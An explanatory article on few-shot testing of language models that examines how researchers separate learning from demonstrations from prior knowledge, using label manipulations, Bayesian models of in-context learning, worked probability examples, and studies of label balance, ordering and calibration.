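# Telling in-context learning from prior knowledge in few-shot tests of language models

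## Few-shot evaluation and two ways to get an answer right

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Training on a very large body of text sets its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute each prediction. In few-shot evaluation, a standard way to test such a model, a tester writes a handful of worked examples of a task into the model's input, adds a new item, and checks whether the model continues with the right answer. The weights do not change during the test, so the examples can affect the answer only as part of the input.

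A model can get a few-shot question right in two ways. It may have learned the rule from the examples, or it may have already learned the rule in training and used the examples only to identify which task the tester wanted. The score is the same in both cases. Much of the research on few-shot tests since 2020 tries to distinguish the two, usually by altering the examples and measuring how the score changes.

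### One prompt, step by step

Researchers call the input text the prompt. The model breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. To write a longer answer it appends a token and runs the computation again. A tester who wants a verdict on a film review therefore has to arrange the text so that the verdict is what naturally follows:

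```
Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect ending.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The cast is superb and the script crackles.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Dull from the first scene to the last.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I laughed all the way home.
Sentiment:
```

Each of the four labelled reviews is a demonstration, meaning an input paired with its answer, and the fifth review is the query. Suppose that after the last "Sentiment:" the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.05, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The tester takes the more likely of the two permitted answers as the model's response.

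The label space of the task is the set of answers it allows, here "positive" and "negative". The mapping is the rule that assigns one of these labels to each review. The model also has a prior, which is what it would tend to answer from its training alone, without any demonstrations. Web text is full of film reviews that appear next to star ratings and words like "loved" or "awful", so the prior for the fifth review very probably favours "positive" already.

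Testers mostly report accuracy, the share of queries on which the likeliest label is the right one. Some also report the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For an answer of several tokens it is a sum, which Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write in essentially this form:

$$\ell = \sum_j \log P_\theta(a^j \mid x, a^{<j})$$

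Here $x$ is the prompt, $a^j$ the $j$-th token of the answer, $a^{<j}$ the answer's earlier tokens and $\theta$ the weights. Log-likelihood can change while accuracy stays the same. If a change to the demonstrations lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.6, the log-likelihood falls from −0.11 to −0.51, but accuracy doesn't change because "positive" is still more probable than "negative". Qian and colleagues make the same point about training, noting that the probability of the right answer can climb steadily without improving accuracy until that answer becomes the most probable.

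### The usual procedure

The practice goes back to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The usual method until then was fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights on thousands or tens of thousands of labelled examples of each task. Brown and colleagues kept the weights fixed. For each test item, they drew K examples at random from the task's training set and put them in the prompt with their correct answers. They called this in-context learning, a term that now covers any use a model makes of demonstrations, whether or not it learns a new rule from them.

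In tasks with two possible answers, they gave the labels meaningful names, "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, which affects what the scores mean. This is sensible if the aim is to get the best performance out of the model, but it also lets the model rely more on prior knowledge, because a model trained on English can infer much more from "True" and "False" than from a bare 1.

The basic procedure has changed little. The tester draws k examples at random from a dataset's training split, with their correct labels, and scores the model on the test split, then repeats this with new draws and reports the average. For example, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made five draws of 16 examples each, uniformly at random.

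Many testers restrict how examples are drawn. *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (2026), a study of business conversations, used up to 100 examples per prompt and kept the classes in the same proportions as in the data. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, prescribes five hand-picked examples per task, with the answers balanced to avoid sets such as four A's and a B.

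Few-shot tests also differ in how often they draw new demonstrations. Brown and colleagues drew new ones for every test item. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) does the same with 16 demonstrations per class, as does *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) with four per query. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a comparison of 30 models, instead uses the same five demonstrations for all test items. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps its set fixed, but with 100, 200 or 300 examples.

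The HELM team chose the fixed set because it is more realistic. Someone with five labelled examples has only those five, whereas a test that draws five new examples for each of 1,000 items can use up to 5,000. With a fixed set, the result depends more on which five are drawn, so the team ran every experiment three times with different sets. The labels are correct in all these variants. Averaging over more draws reduces the effect of chance, but it cannot show whether the model got its right answers from the examples or from prior knowledge.

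Few-shot scores are still a normal part of how developers present new models, above all base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training in following instructions. In November 2026 the Russian company Yandex published *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report that compares its new model with several recent rivals. Most of the tests of knowledge and core skills in it use five demonstrations. (For its hardest reasoning problems Yandex switched to zero-shot prompts, which contain no demonstrations.)

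One of those five-shot tests, WikiWebFacts, consists of short factual questions in Russian, such as which city gave the jalapeño pepper its name. Yandex's model scored 86.5%. The demonstrations are five other trivia questions with their answers. They don't include the fact that the city is Xalapa, or the answer to any other test question, so the model must have learned those answers in training. The demonstrations can have done little more than show the model what form its reply should take. Although the score is few-shot, Yandex's report lists the test under factual knowledge.

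Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, also show that stored knowledge affects few-shot scores. They trained a second network to store material from a large text corpus and attached it to a frozen model. Averaged over 13 tasks, this raised scores by 1.4 to 1.9 points with no demonstrations and by 1.2 to 1.6 points with five, so the demonstrations did not replace what the second network had stored.

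The reasons testers give for including demonstrations also concern communication more than teaching. *OLMES* recommends them as an effective and universal way to convey a task to a model. Qian and colleagues explain that a base model may struggle to infer the intended task from a short prompt, and that solved examples make it clear. Using 26 small models, they compared pairs of test set-ups that differed in only one choice to see which gave a more informative signal of progress during training. Five-shot prompts did so in 70% of the comparisons with zero-shot prompts.

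Subtracting the zero-shot score from the few-shot score does not reliably measure learning, because the zero-shot score can understate what the model already knew. A model can know how to judge film reviews and still do badly on a zero-shot prompt, because nothing in the prompt makes clear that a one-word verdict should come next. Some or all of the gain from demonstrations may come from clarifying the expected answer.

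### Three things that papers call "random"

Researchers use "random" in three senses in this literature, and Min and colleagues use all three in a single paper. In a random draw, the tester picks the reviews for the prompt by chance and keeps their correct labels. With random labels, the tester picks "positive" or "negative" for each review by chance, so about half the labels are correct. With random words as labels, the tester also replaces the label space, picking two arbitrary English words and assigning them to the reviews by chance.

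Two further manipulations involve no chance in the pairing but are easy to confuse with these. Meaningless labels have no relation to the task, but the tester assigns them consistently, so that every favourable review gets "foo" and every unfavourable one "bar". Swapped labels are the ordinary labels consistently exchanged, with praise marked "negative". The same four reviews would look like this under each treatment:

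| Review | Correct labels | Random labels | Random words | Meaningless labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film… | positive | negative | lantern | foo | negative |
| Two hours I will never… | negative | negative | gravel | bar | positive |
| The cast is superb… | positive | positive | gravel | foo | negative |
| Dull from the first scene… | negative | positive | lantern | bar | positive |

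A model that relies on its prior has what it needs in the first two columns of labels, because the words "positive" and "negative" are there and so are the reviews. In the "foo" and "bar" column the prior offers no help with which word goes with praise, and only the pairs supply it. In the last column the prior and the pairs point to opposite answers. The random-words column has neither a familiar label space nor a consistent rule, which is why a good score on "lantern" and "gravel" would be very strange. (Min and colleagues were after something else with it, namely how much the label space contributes.)

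### Recognising a task and learning one

Brown and colleagues explained in a footnote that their terms, including "few-shot", were neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises patterns from its training. In their discussion of GPT-3's limitations, they described a spectrum. At one end, the model has seen demonstrations just like these in training. Further along, it knows the task in a different format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the far end, it learns a new skill. They suspected that GPT-3's position on this spectrum varied with the task. They thought it must have learned translation in training, whereas unscrambling words or using invented ones looked more like learning something new.

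The standard definitions of the two extremes come from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, who went on to test them with random and meaningless labels. Task recognition means that the model uses the demonstrations only to identify a task it knows and then answers from its prior. When nothing but task recognition is at work,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_K, y_K)) = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, X, Y)$$

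where $x_{\text{test}}$ is the query, $y$ a possible answer, $(x_1, y_1)$ the input and label of the first demonstration and so on up to the K-th, $X$ the collection of all the inputs and $Y$ the collection of all the labels. On the left is the probability of an answer given the query and the K input-label pairs. On the right is its probability given the query and the two collections, without the information about which label belongs to which input. If the two sides are equal, the pairing makes no difference.

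The film-review prompt, for example, has two "positive" labels and two "negative" ones, which can be assigned to the four reviews in six ways. One is correct, one is exactly backwards, and the other four label two reviews correctly and two incorrectly. A model that only recognises the task gives the query the same probability of "positive" under all six.

In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs. The pairing then matters, so the equation fails and wrong labels should reduce accuracy.

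The line between the two is less sharp than the equation implies. Suppose a model is given four demonstrations with swapped labels and then labels "I laughed all the way home" as "negative". The demonstrations clearly affected the answer, but the model may only have used them to choose between two rules it had from training, one that names the sentiment and one that names its opposite. That would be a subtler kind of recognition. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that maps patterns in the demonstrations back to concepts from training could count as performing an advanced form of task recognition.

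The word "learning" is similarly loose. Min and colleagues define learning in the strict sense as capturing the relation between input and label in the demonstrations, and their experiments with random labels made them doubt that models were doing this. They allow that learning in a broader sense includes adapting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the format. A model can do all of that while ignoring which label goes with which review.

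If the aim is to sort film reviews, accuracy on film reviews is the right measure, however the model achieves it. But that score can mislead when it is used as evidence about other tasks. In HELM's few-shot test on the IMDB collection of film reviews, nine models reached an accuracy of around 95%, one of them with only 7.5 billion weights, and a model with 350 million weights reached 78.4%, where guessing gives 50%. These scores are evidence that the models can tell praise from complaint, which they had every opportunity to learn in training, but not that they can learn a classification rule from a few examples. Some models may even have trained on the test reviews. The HELM team generally had no access to the training data and could not rule this out.

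Min and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may not work on a task whose mapping the model does not already know. For example, an insurer's staff might sort incoming letters into "class 4" and "class 7" by a house rule that has never been published, so the model has no prior knowledge of it. A model that can learn a mapping from input-label pairs has some chance of sorting the letters correctly after seeing a few dozen labelled examples, while a model that can only recognise tasks it already knows would have to guess. The two models could still have identical scores on film reviews.

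## Theory: why correctly labelled examples fit both explanations

Made-up numbers show how two models could tie on film reviews while working in opposite ways. Suppose a test has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, so that guessing scores 50%, and two imaginary models take it. The recogniser learned in training to tell praise from complaint, and uses the demonstrations only to identify the task. The learner has nothing in its weights that connects "positive" and "negative" with reviews, and takes the rule entirely from the input-label pairs. With correct labels, both get 90% of the queries right. Their expected scores under each treatment of the labels are:

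| Model | Correct labels | Random labels | Meaningless labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Learner | 90% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

When the labels are random, the learner has no rule to find. With the labels "foo" and "bar", the recogniser has to guess which word goes with praise, so it is right half the time. When the labels are swapped, the learner follows the swap on 90% of the queries, but the original answers still count as correct, so it gets only 10% right.

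With correct labels there is no difference to detect, however many draws the tester averages over.

A real model may have both abilities, in which case one altered condition is also not enough to show which it uses on the ordinary test. For example, a model might learn a mapping when the label words are unfamiliar and otherwise answer from its prior. It would score 90% in all four columns. Its result with "foo" and "bar" would show that it can learn from pairs, even though it answers the ordinary test from its prior.

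### One formula for both

The recogniser and the learner can also be extreme settings of a single calculation, according to the Bayesian account of in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats each training document as the product of a hidden "concept", such as "short biography", that determines what tends to follow what. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The examples suggest a biography, where a nationality often follows a name.

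For a few-shot test, each concept is a candidate task. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives each candidate's weight after the demonstrations:

$$p(\text{task} \mid \text{examples}) \propto p(\text{examples} \mid \text{task}) \times p(\text{task})$$

Here $p(\text{task})$ is the weight that training gave the candidate, and $p(\text{examples} \mid \text{task})$ is the probability that the candidate would produce these examples. The sign $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The model's answer is then an average of the answers the candidates would give, in proportion to their weights:

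$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \text{examples}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \text{task}) \; p(\text{task} \mid \text{examples})$$

If training put nearly all the weight on one mapping, the pairs in a short prompt can hardly shift it, and the model behaves like the recogniser. If training spread the weight evenly, as it should between "foo means praise" and "bar means praise", the pairs determine which mapping the model uses, and it behaves like the learner. Most models would fall between these extremes, at a point that depends on the task and the number of demonstrations.

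The wording of the reviews, the label words and the layout all make some candidate tasks more likely than others. Random labels remove only the evidence in how reviews are paired with labels. Xie and colleagues proved that longer examples reduce prediction error in their setting, so the inputs also help to identify the task.

Their main theorem is that the model's predictions become as accurate as possible in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations. The proof shows that if the average demonstration favours the true task, the weight of each wrong candidate relative to the true one shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate. However, the joins between demonstrations are unnatural text and add misleading evidence. In a real biography, an occupation tends to follow "German", not the name of another famous person. The theorem therefore requires the signal inside each example to outweigh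 the error from the joins. It also assumes that the model reproduces the statistics of its training text perfectly and that the demonstrated task is one of the concepts in that text.

Xie and colleagues tested what happens without that last condition. They generated artificial text from five concepts and trained small models on it. In-context accuracy rose as the prompts grew from zero to 64 demonstrations, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. So even at the learning end of the scale, this account describes a choice among mappings that training has already made available. On this theory, a model can learn an insurer's private rule for sorting letters only if training gave some prior probability to rules of that kind. Xie and colleagues do suggest that models might reach some new tasks by recombining familiar parts, such as a known meaning with a known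 sentence pattern.

### A worked example

This example applies Bayes' rule, with invented numbers, to three candidate mappings from film reviews to labels. Before any demonstrations, the usual mapping has a weight of 0.99, the swapped mapping has 0.001, and the remaining 0.009 is on the possibility that the labels are unrelated to the reviews. Under the usual and swapped mappings, each label follows the mapping 90% of the time and is otherwise a mistake. Under the third, each label is a coin toss.

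All three candidates agree about the reviews, the label words and the layout, so that evidence cancels and only the pairing counts. A demonstration that fits the usual mapping has a probability of 0.9 under that mapping, 0.1 under the swapped one and 0.5 under coin tosses. Multiplying these up and rescaling gives:

| Demonstrations | Weight on usual mapping | Weight on swapped mapping | Weight on unrelated labels | Probability of "positive" for a favourable review |
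|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| Four correct | 0.999 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Three swapped | 0.348 | 0.256 | 0.396 | 0.54 |
| Four swapped | 0.075 | 0.498 | 0.427 | 0.33 |
| Sixteen random, eight right | 0.030 | under 0.001 | 0.970 | 0.51 |

Four correct examples change almost nothing, because the model would have answered "positive" without them. A second model might start with weights of 0.495 each on the usual and swapped mappings, and 0.01 on unrelated labels. Its probability of answering "positive" starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.90 after the same four examples. Only the second model has learned the mapping from the examples, but a tester cannot tell the two models apart from their few-shot answers alone.

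Swapped examples do separate the two explanations. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of the swapped mapping by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The usual mapping starts 990 times as likely as the swapped one, so three swapped examples, which multiply the odds by 9³ = 729, are not enough to change the answer. Four multiply them by 9⁴ = 6,561, which makes the swapped mapping about 6.6 times as likely as the usual one and changes the answer to "negative". The third candidate splits its probability evenly between the two answers, so it pulls the result towards one half but doesn't affect which answer wins.

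With sixteen random labels, of which eight happen to be right, the right and wrong labels cancel, so the usual mapping is still 990 times as likely as the swapped one and the answer stays the same. However, coin tosses are about 3,500 times as likely as a rule that holds 90% of the time to produce eight mistakes in sixteen. Nearly all the weight therefore moves to "unrelated labels", and the model's confidence falls from about 0.90 to 0.51. Accuracy on these queries is unchanged, but the log-likelihood drops from −0.11 to −0.67. Experiments on real models have also found that log-likelihood falls under random labels.

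Random labels don't always split evenly, though. In about 23% of random labellings of sixteen reviews, ten or more labels are wrong, so the wrong labels outnumber the right ones by at least four and this model switches to the swapped mapping. Its accuracy is then 10%, which lowers its average over many random labellings to about 72%, 18 points below its accuracy with correct labels.

If a real model loses only a point or so under random labels, it must therefore have a stronger prior than this one or update more weakly. For the average loss to fall below one point, the model would have to keep the usual mapping until thirteen of the sixteen labels were wrong. That requires either prior odds of more than 43 million to one (9⁸) in favour of the usual mapping, or odds of 990 to one with each demonstration given only a third of its proper weight. These two models would be hard to tell apart by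 their answers, since both would switch only after nine or ten swapped examples in a row.

### A guarantee for recognition, and its terms

A few-shot test uses only a few demonstrations, so a result that assumes infinitely many describes it poorly. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a version for finite numbers, also assuming that the training text mixes hidden tasks. The number of demonstrations a model needs grows only moderately (polynomially) as the required accuracy and certainty increase. The paper concludes that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

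The result rests on several assumptions:

- The trained model's next-token probabilities are close to those of the training text.
- Within any one task, two passages separated by a line break are nearly independent.
- No token ever has a probability below some fixed minimum, whatever the task and the preceding text.
- Every task has at least some minimum weight in the training mixture.
- The tasks are clearly distinguishable, and the right label is sufficiently more probable than the alternatives.

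Wies and colleagues measure how distinguishable two tasks are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that an example from one task provides against the other. The relative weight of the wrong tasks shrinks exponentially with both this divergence and the number of demonstrations. This guarantee also holds for prompts with randomly flipped labels.

This supports the recognition explanation less than it appears to, because the requirement about distinguishable tasks excludes the case that matters most here. For the step that covers flipped labels, the divergence must exceed $8 \log \frac{1}{c_1 c_2}$, where $c_1$ is at most 1 and measures how independent the passages are, and $c_2$ is the minimum token probability. In the worked example, the usual mapping gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1, so $c_2$ is at most 0.1 and the required divergence is at least 18.4, but the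 divergence between the usual and the swapped mapping is only 1.76.

Other numbers would not help, because two tasks with the same inputs that differ only in a one-token label cannot diverge by more than $\log \frac{1}{c_2}$, which is at most an eighth of what the proof needs. The guarantee therefore covers telling sentiment labelling from, say, translation, but not from the same task with swapped labels. It makes sense that random flips do no harm when the task can be identified from the reviews alone. Wies and colleagues also leave open what happens with tasks not in the training mixture.

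### When models go beyond the list

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) presents a Bayesian model that can do more than choose from a fixed list of tasks. Its training tasks are linear functions grouped into clusters. Demonstrations can change the weights of the clusters, which corresponds to recognition, or move a cluster's centre towards the demonstrated function, which corresponds to learning. The change in weights matters most when there are few examples, but the movement becomes dominant as more are added. Random labels should therefore do little harm at first but start to hurt as their number grows. Lin and Lee found this pattern in real language models when they used more than the 32 demonstrations of earlier tests.

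They also gave GPT-4 demonstrations of an altered form of addition. After two examples, its answers matched ordinary addition 66% of the time and the altered rule 4% of the time. After sixteen, they matched ordinary addition 15% of the time and the altered rule 83% of the time. As in the worked example, a strong prior gave way as contrary examples accumulated, but more gradually.

A single example can also lead a model to recognize a familiar task other than the intended one. Lin and Lee showed GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about bananas. The model should have translated the second question, but instead answered it in Korean, saying that bananas are yellow.

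Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study where the balance between recognising and learning comes from in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on three kinds of artificial task. In the simplest, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network predicts the next ball. They describe two good strategies for this task. The memorising predictor works out which of the D urns the balls came from and answers from its known contents. They relate this to task retrieval, their term for recognition. The generalising predictor estimates the contents from the balls drawn so far, which works just as well for an urn that never appeared in training. They relate this to task learning.

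They then asked which mixture of the two a rational learner would adopt if it preferred simple solutions and drew on its training data with diminishing returns. Their formula for the log odds of memorising over generalising is

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is the advantage of memorising in fitting the training data, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the cost of its greater complexity. The exponent $1-\alpha$ makes evidence accumulate more slowly than the data. Early in training the complexity term dominates, so networks generalise. As training continues the better fit of memorising wins out, and this takes longer when there are more tasks to memorise. After fitting just three numbers ($\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$) for each kind of task, Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the networks' outputs very closely.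 The average $R^2$, the share of variation explained, was 0.97 for linear regression. For classification the average agreement was 0.92, and for the urns the average rank correlation was 0.97.

If this carries over to language models, the variety of their training data and the length of training partly determine whether they tend to recognise tasks or learn them from the prompt. The two strategies can also coexist in one model. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that a small transformer used Bayesian retrieval for trained tasks and extrapolated from the context for new ones. It developed the ability to extrapolate only when the training tasks were varied enough.

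The urn experiments differ greatly from tests on film reviews, however. Wurgaft and colleagues considered only two strategies, and tested their formula only on the kind of sequences the networks had trained on. They also knew exactly how many tasks there were, and nobody can give that number for web text.

### Do real language models update this way?

Coin tosses are a convenient check because the right answer is known. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads after $h$ heads in $t$ tosses should be $(1+h)/(2+t)$. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that their errors come mainly from poor priors. But in *BayesBench* (2026), over 100 tosses, smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to one half, while larger models often became overconfident,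 with estimates moving towards 0 or 1.

Another check on the Bayesian account doesn't require a known answer. If a Bayesian learner continues a sequence by sampling from its own predictions, those predictions should not drift on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this property, called the martingale property. They regard the Bayesian hypothesis as falsified. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context, but do far better when they can reason step by step and run code. That improvement does little to support the Bayesian account of few-shot classification, because the tester usually reads off the next token before the model can reason or run code.

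The network design itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained a transformer with 2.8 million weights to infer which class of rule had produced a set of examples. Its uncertainty matched the exact Bayesian answer to within 0.01 bits. Leading general-purpose models behaved in a roughly Bayesian way on the same tasks, but with errors about 55 times as large. (That figure is only a rough guide, since Dalal and colleagues had to estimate the large models' probabilities from partial output.)

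The larger gap in the theory is the prior. It is given in the worked example, but for a real model nobody knows the candidate tasks or their weights, as *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. A tester has to infer them from the same answers that the theory is supposed to explain, which makes it easy to adjust the theory to fit results that are already known. For instance, *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes prompts with assorted nonsense labels, such as "vex" and "orb", for a query whose sensible answer was "dog". Since these labels match no familiar concept, the paper argues, the Bayesian account predicts that sensible answers should re-emerge. But all four models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%, and put 42–67% on the nonsense words. A defender can reply that "answer with one of the words shown above" is itself a task that models learn in training. That may be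 true, but the theory did not specify this task in advance.

The account is more convincing when it predicts results that were not used to fit it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) made such predictions for personality questions in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed a language model up to 128 answers that a particular type of person, such as a narcissist, would give. They then fitted a prior and a rate of updating to part of the model's behaviour and predicted the rest. The average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. Their formula has the model update less with each further example, which is the weaker updating that the worked example allowed for. They also tested sentences from financial news, with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" consistently exchanged. The model needed many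 examples, rather than four, to switch to the new labels, and according to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) small models do not switch at all.

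## What changes from one random draw of examples to the next

The calculations so far treated the demonstrations as fixed. In a real test the tester draws them at random, and the same model can score very differently on two draws from the same dataset. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested a system that answers questions about short videos five times, each time with a different worked example in the prompt. On one benchmark the score ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. A tester who had stopped after the first example would have reported a gain of 16.1 points over a prompt with no example. The average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which could easily have been chance.

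Draws differ in how many examples have each label, in the order of the examples, and in how closely the examples resemble the query. Any of these differences can change a model's answers even if the model learns nothing about which inputs go with which label.

### Label balance

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a 2.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews in its prompt. When one label was more common in the prompt, the model predicted it far too often, even though the test set had equal numbers of each. The researchers called this majority-label bias. It also appeared on factual questions, where 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although only 24.7% of the correct answers did.

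On the Bayesian account, this is a reasonable response to a misleading sample. If three of the four example reviews are favourable, the coin-toss formula, $(1+h)/(2+t)$, gives an estimate that about 67% of all reviews are favourable, which is a good reason to answer "positive" when a review is ambiguous. The model has then learned only how common each label seems to be from the demonstrations.

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, found signs of this kind of updating in Qwen2.5 models. They inserted one extra example into a fixed prompt and measured the model's general leaning towards each label. The lower the probability the model had given the new example's label, the further its leaning shifted towards that label.

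Lopsided draws are common when there are few examples. Suppose the tester draws k examples independently from a large dataset with two equally common labels. The first example can have either label, and each of the other k − 1 matches it with probability one half, so the chance that all k carry the same label is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2^{1-k}$$

| Examples (k) | Equal split | At least three quarters with one label | All with one label |
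|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 27.3% | 28.9% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 19.6% | 7.7% | 0.003% |

A tester who makes five random draws of four examples each has a 49% chance of getting at least one draw in which all four examples have the same label. If the tester keeps one set throughout the test, a bad draw affects every answer.

The effect of an unbalanced draw also depends on which label is in the majority. Ahmad and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as an automatic judge that accepts or rejects answers. They kept 200 answers fixed and changed only the judge's four demonstrations. People accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted about 55% when the demonstrations were balanced and 58% when three of the four were rejections. When three of the four were acceptances, it accepted 86%, with 66 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections. They suggest that the judge already tended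 to accept answers, so extra acceptances strengthened that tendency while extra rejections only worked against it. The exact size of the jump is uncertain because it comes from a single set of demonstrations, which also had a different mix of question types.

### Order

The order of the examples can change the results even when the labels are balanced. For one set of four reviews, Zhao and colleagues found that reordering alone moved GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model tended to repeat labels from near the end of the prompt, which they called recency bias. When three favourable reviews came first and an unfavourable one last, it answered "negative" to nearly 90% of the queries, so the last label had more influence than the majority label.

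Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy on film reviews, while others were close to guessing, mostly because the model gave nearly every query the same label. A good order for one model could be a bad one for another. The same order scored 88.7% with one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% with a smaller size. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation across orders (the typical distance from the average) was 0.6 points on film reviews and 7.3 points on a harder task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

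The average effect is smaller in more recent models than in these older ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave 15 models ten sets of examples, each in ten different orders. The standard deviation in accuracy was 1.97 points when only the order changed and 2.25 points when only the set changed, so order mattered almost as much as the choice of examples.

Some individual effects were larger than the averages. On DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.8 points when only the order of the examples changed. Its accuracy averaged 32.6% over 128 orders, but rose to 63.7% when Li and colleagues used the order that had done best on separate labelled data. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, was more sensitive to order than to the choice of examples. Li and colleagues did not test any of the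 largest commercial models.

Order effects are a problem for the simple Bayesian account. If the examples are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the product is the same in any order. The account could allow for the task to change partway through a text, which would make recent examples more informative, but that doesn't fit Tan and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5 models tended to shift away from the most recent label.

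Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction, contextual calibration. The tester replaces the query with content-free text, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. With one unfavourable and one favourable review in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A", whereas an unbiased model would give 50%. The tester then divides each label's probability for a real query by its probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the larger result. If the model gave "positive" 58% and "negative" 42% for a real query, the results would be 0.94 and 1.10, so the corrected answer would be "negative".

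Calibration improved GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 points, but Lu and colleagues found that accuracy still varied a great deal with the order of the examples after calibration. Tan and colleagues tested a version of the method, which lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points on one Qwen2.5 model and raised it by 0.8 points on a larger one.

### When every label is the same

*In-Context Fixation*, by Ming Liu of Amazon, studies the most lopsided draw, in which every example has the same label. In the main task, models decide whether a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fits a dog or a cat. Liu showed eight examples, all labelled "cat", to six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights, then asked them to classify descriptions of dogs. Accuracy on these queries was 0% to 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

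The second range needs care because the balanced prompts gave very uneven results. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 51% with a standard deviation of 39 points, so it was no better than guessing even before Liu made the labels uniform. The strongest evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, which scored 86% with a standard deviation of 7 points on balanced prompts and 0% on uniform ones. Liu counted only queries from the class that was missing from the labels. On a balanced test, a model that always answers "cat" would get every cat right and score 50%, which a tester could mistake for not understanding the task.

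One contrary example makes a large difference. Qwen3-8B got 42% of the dogs right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were. A single correct "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last, but had no effect when placed first.

Liu argues that some of these findings contradict the Bayesian account, but grants that identical labels are strong evidence for a task with a constant answer. The jump between seven and eight does not contradict the account, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a label is correct 90% of the time under the usual mapping, and is "cat" 99% of the time under an "always cat" rule. Each cat labelled "cat" multiplies the odds of "always cat" against the usual mapping by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, so eight of them multiply the odds by only 2.1. A dog labelled "dog" multiplies them by 0.01/0.9, a 90-fold reduction. Replacing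 one of the eight cats with a dog therefore makes "always cat" 99 times less likely relative to the usual mapping.

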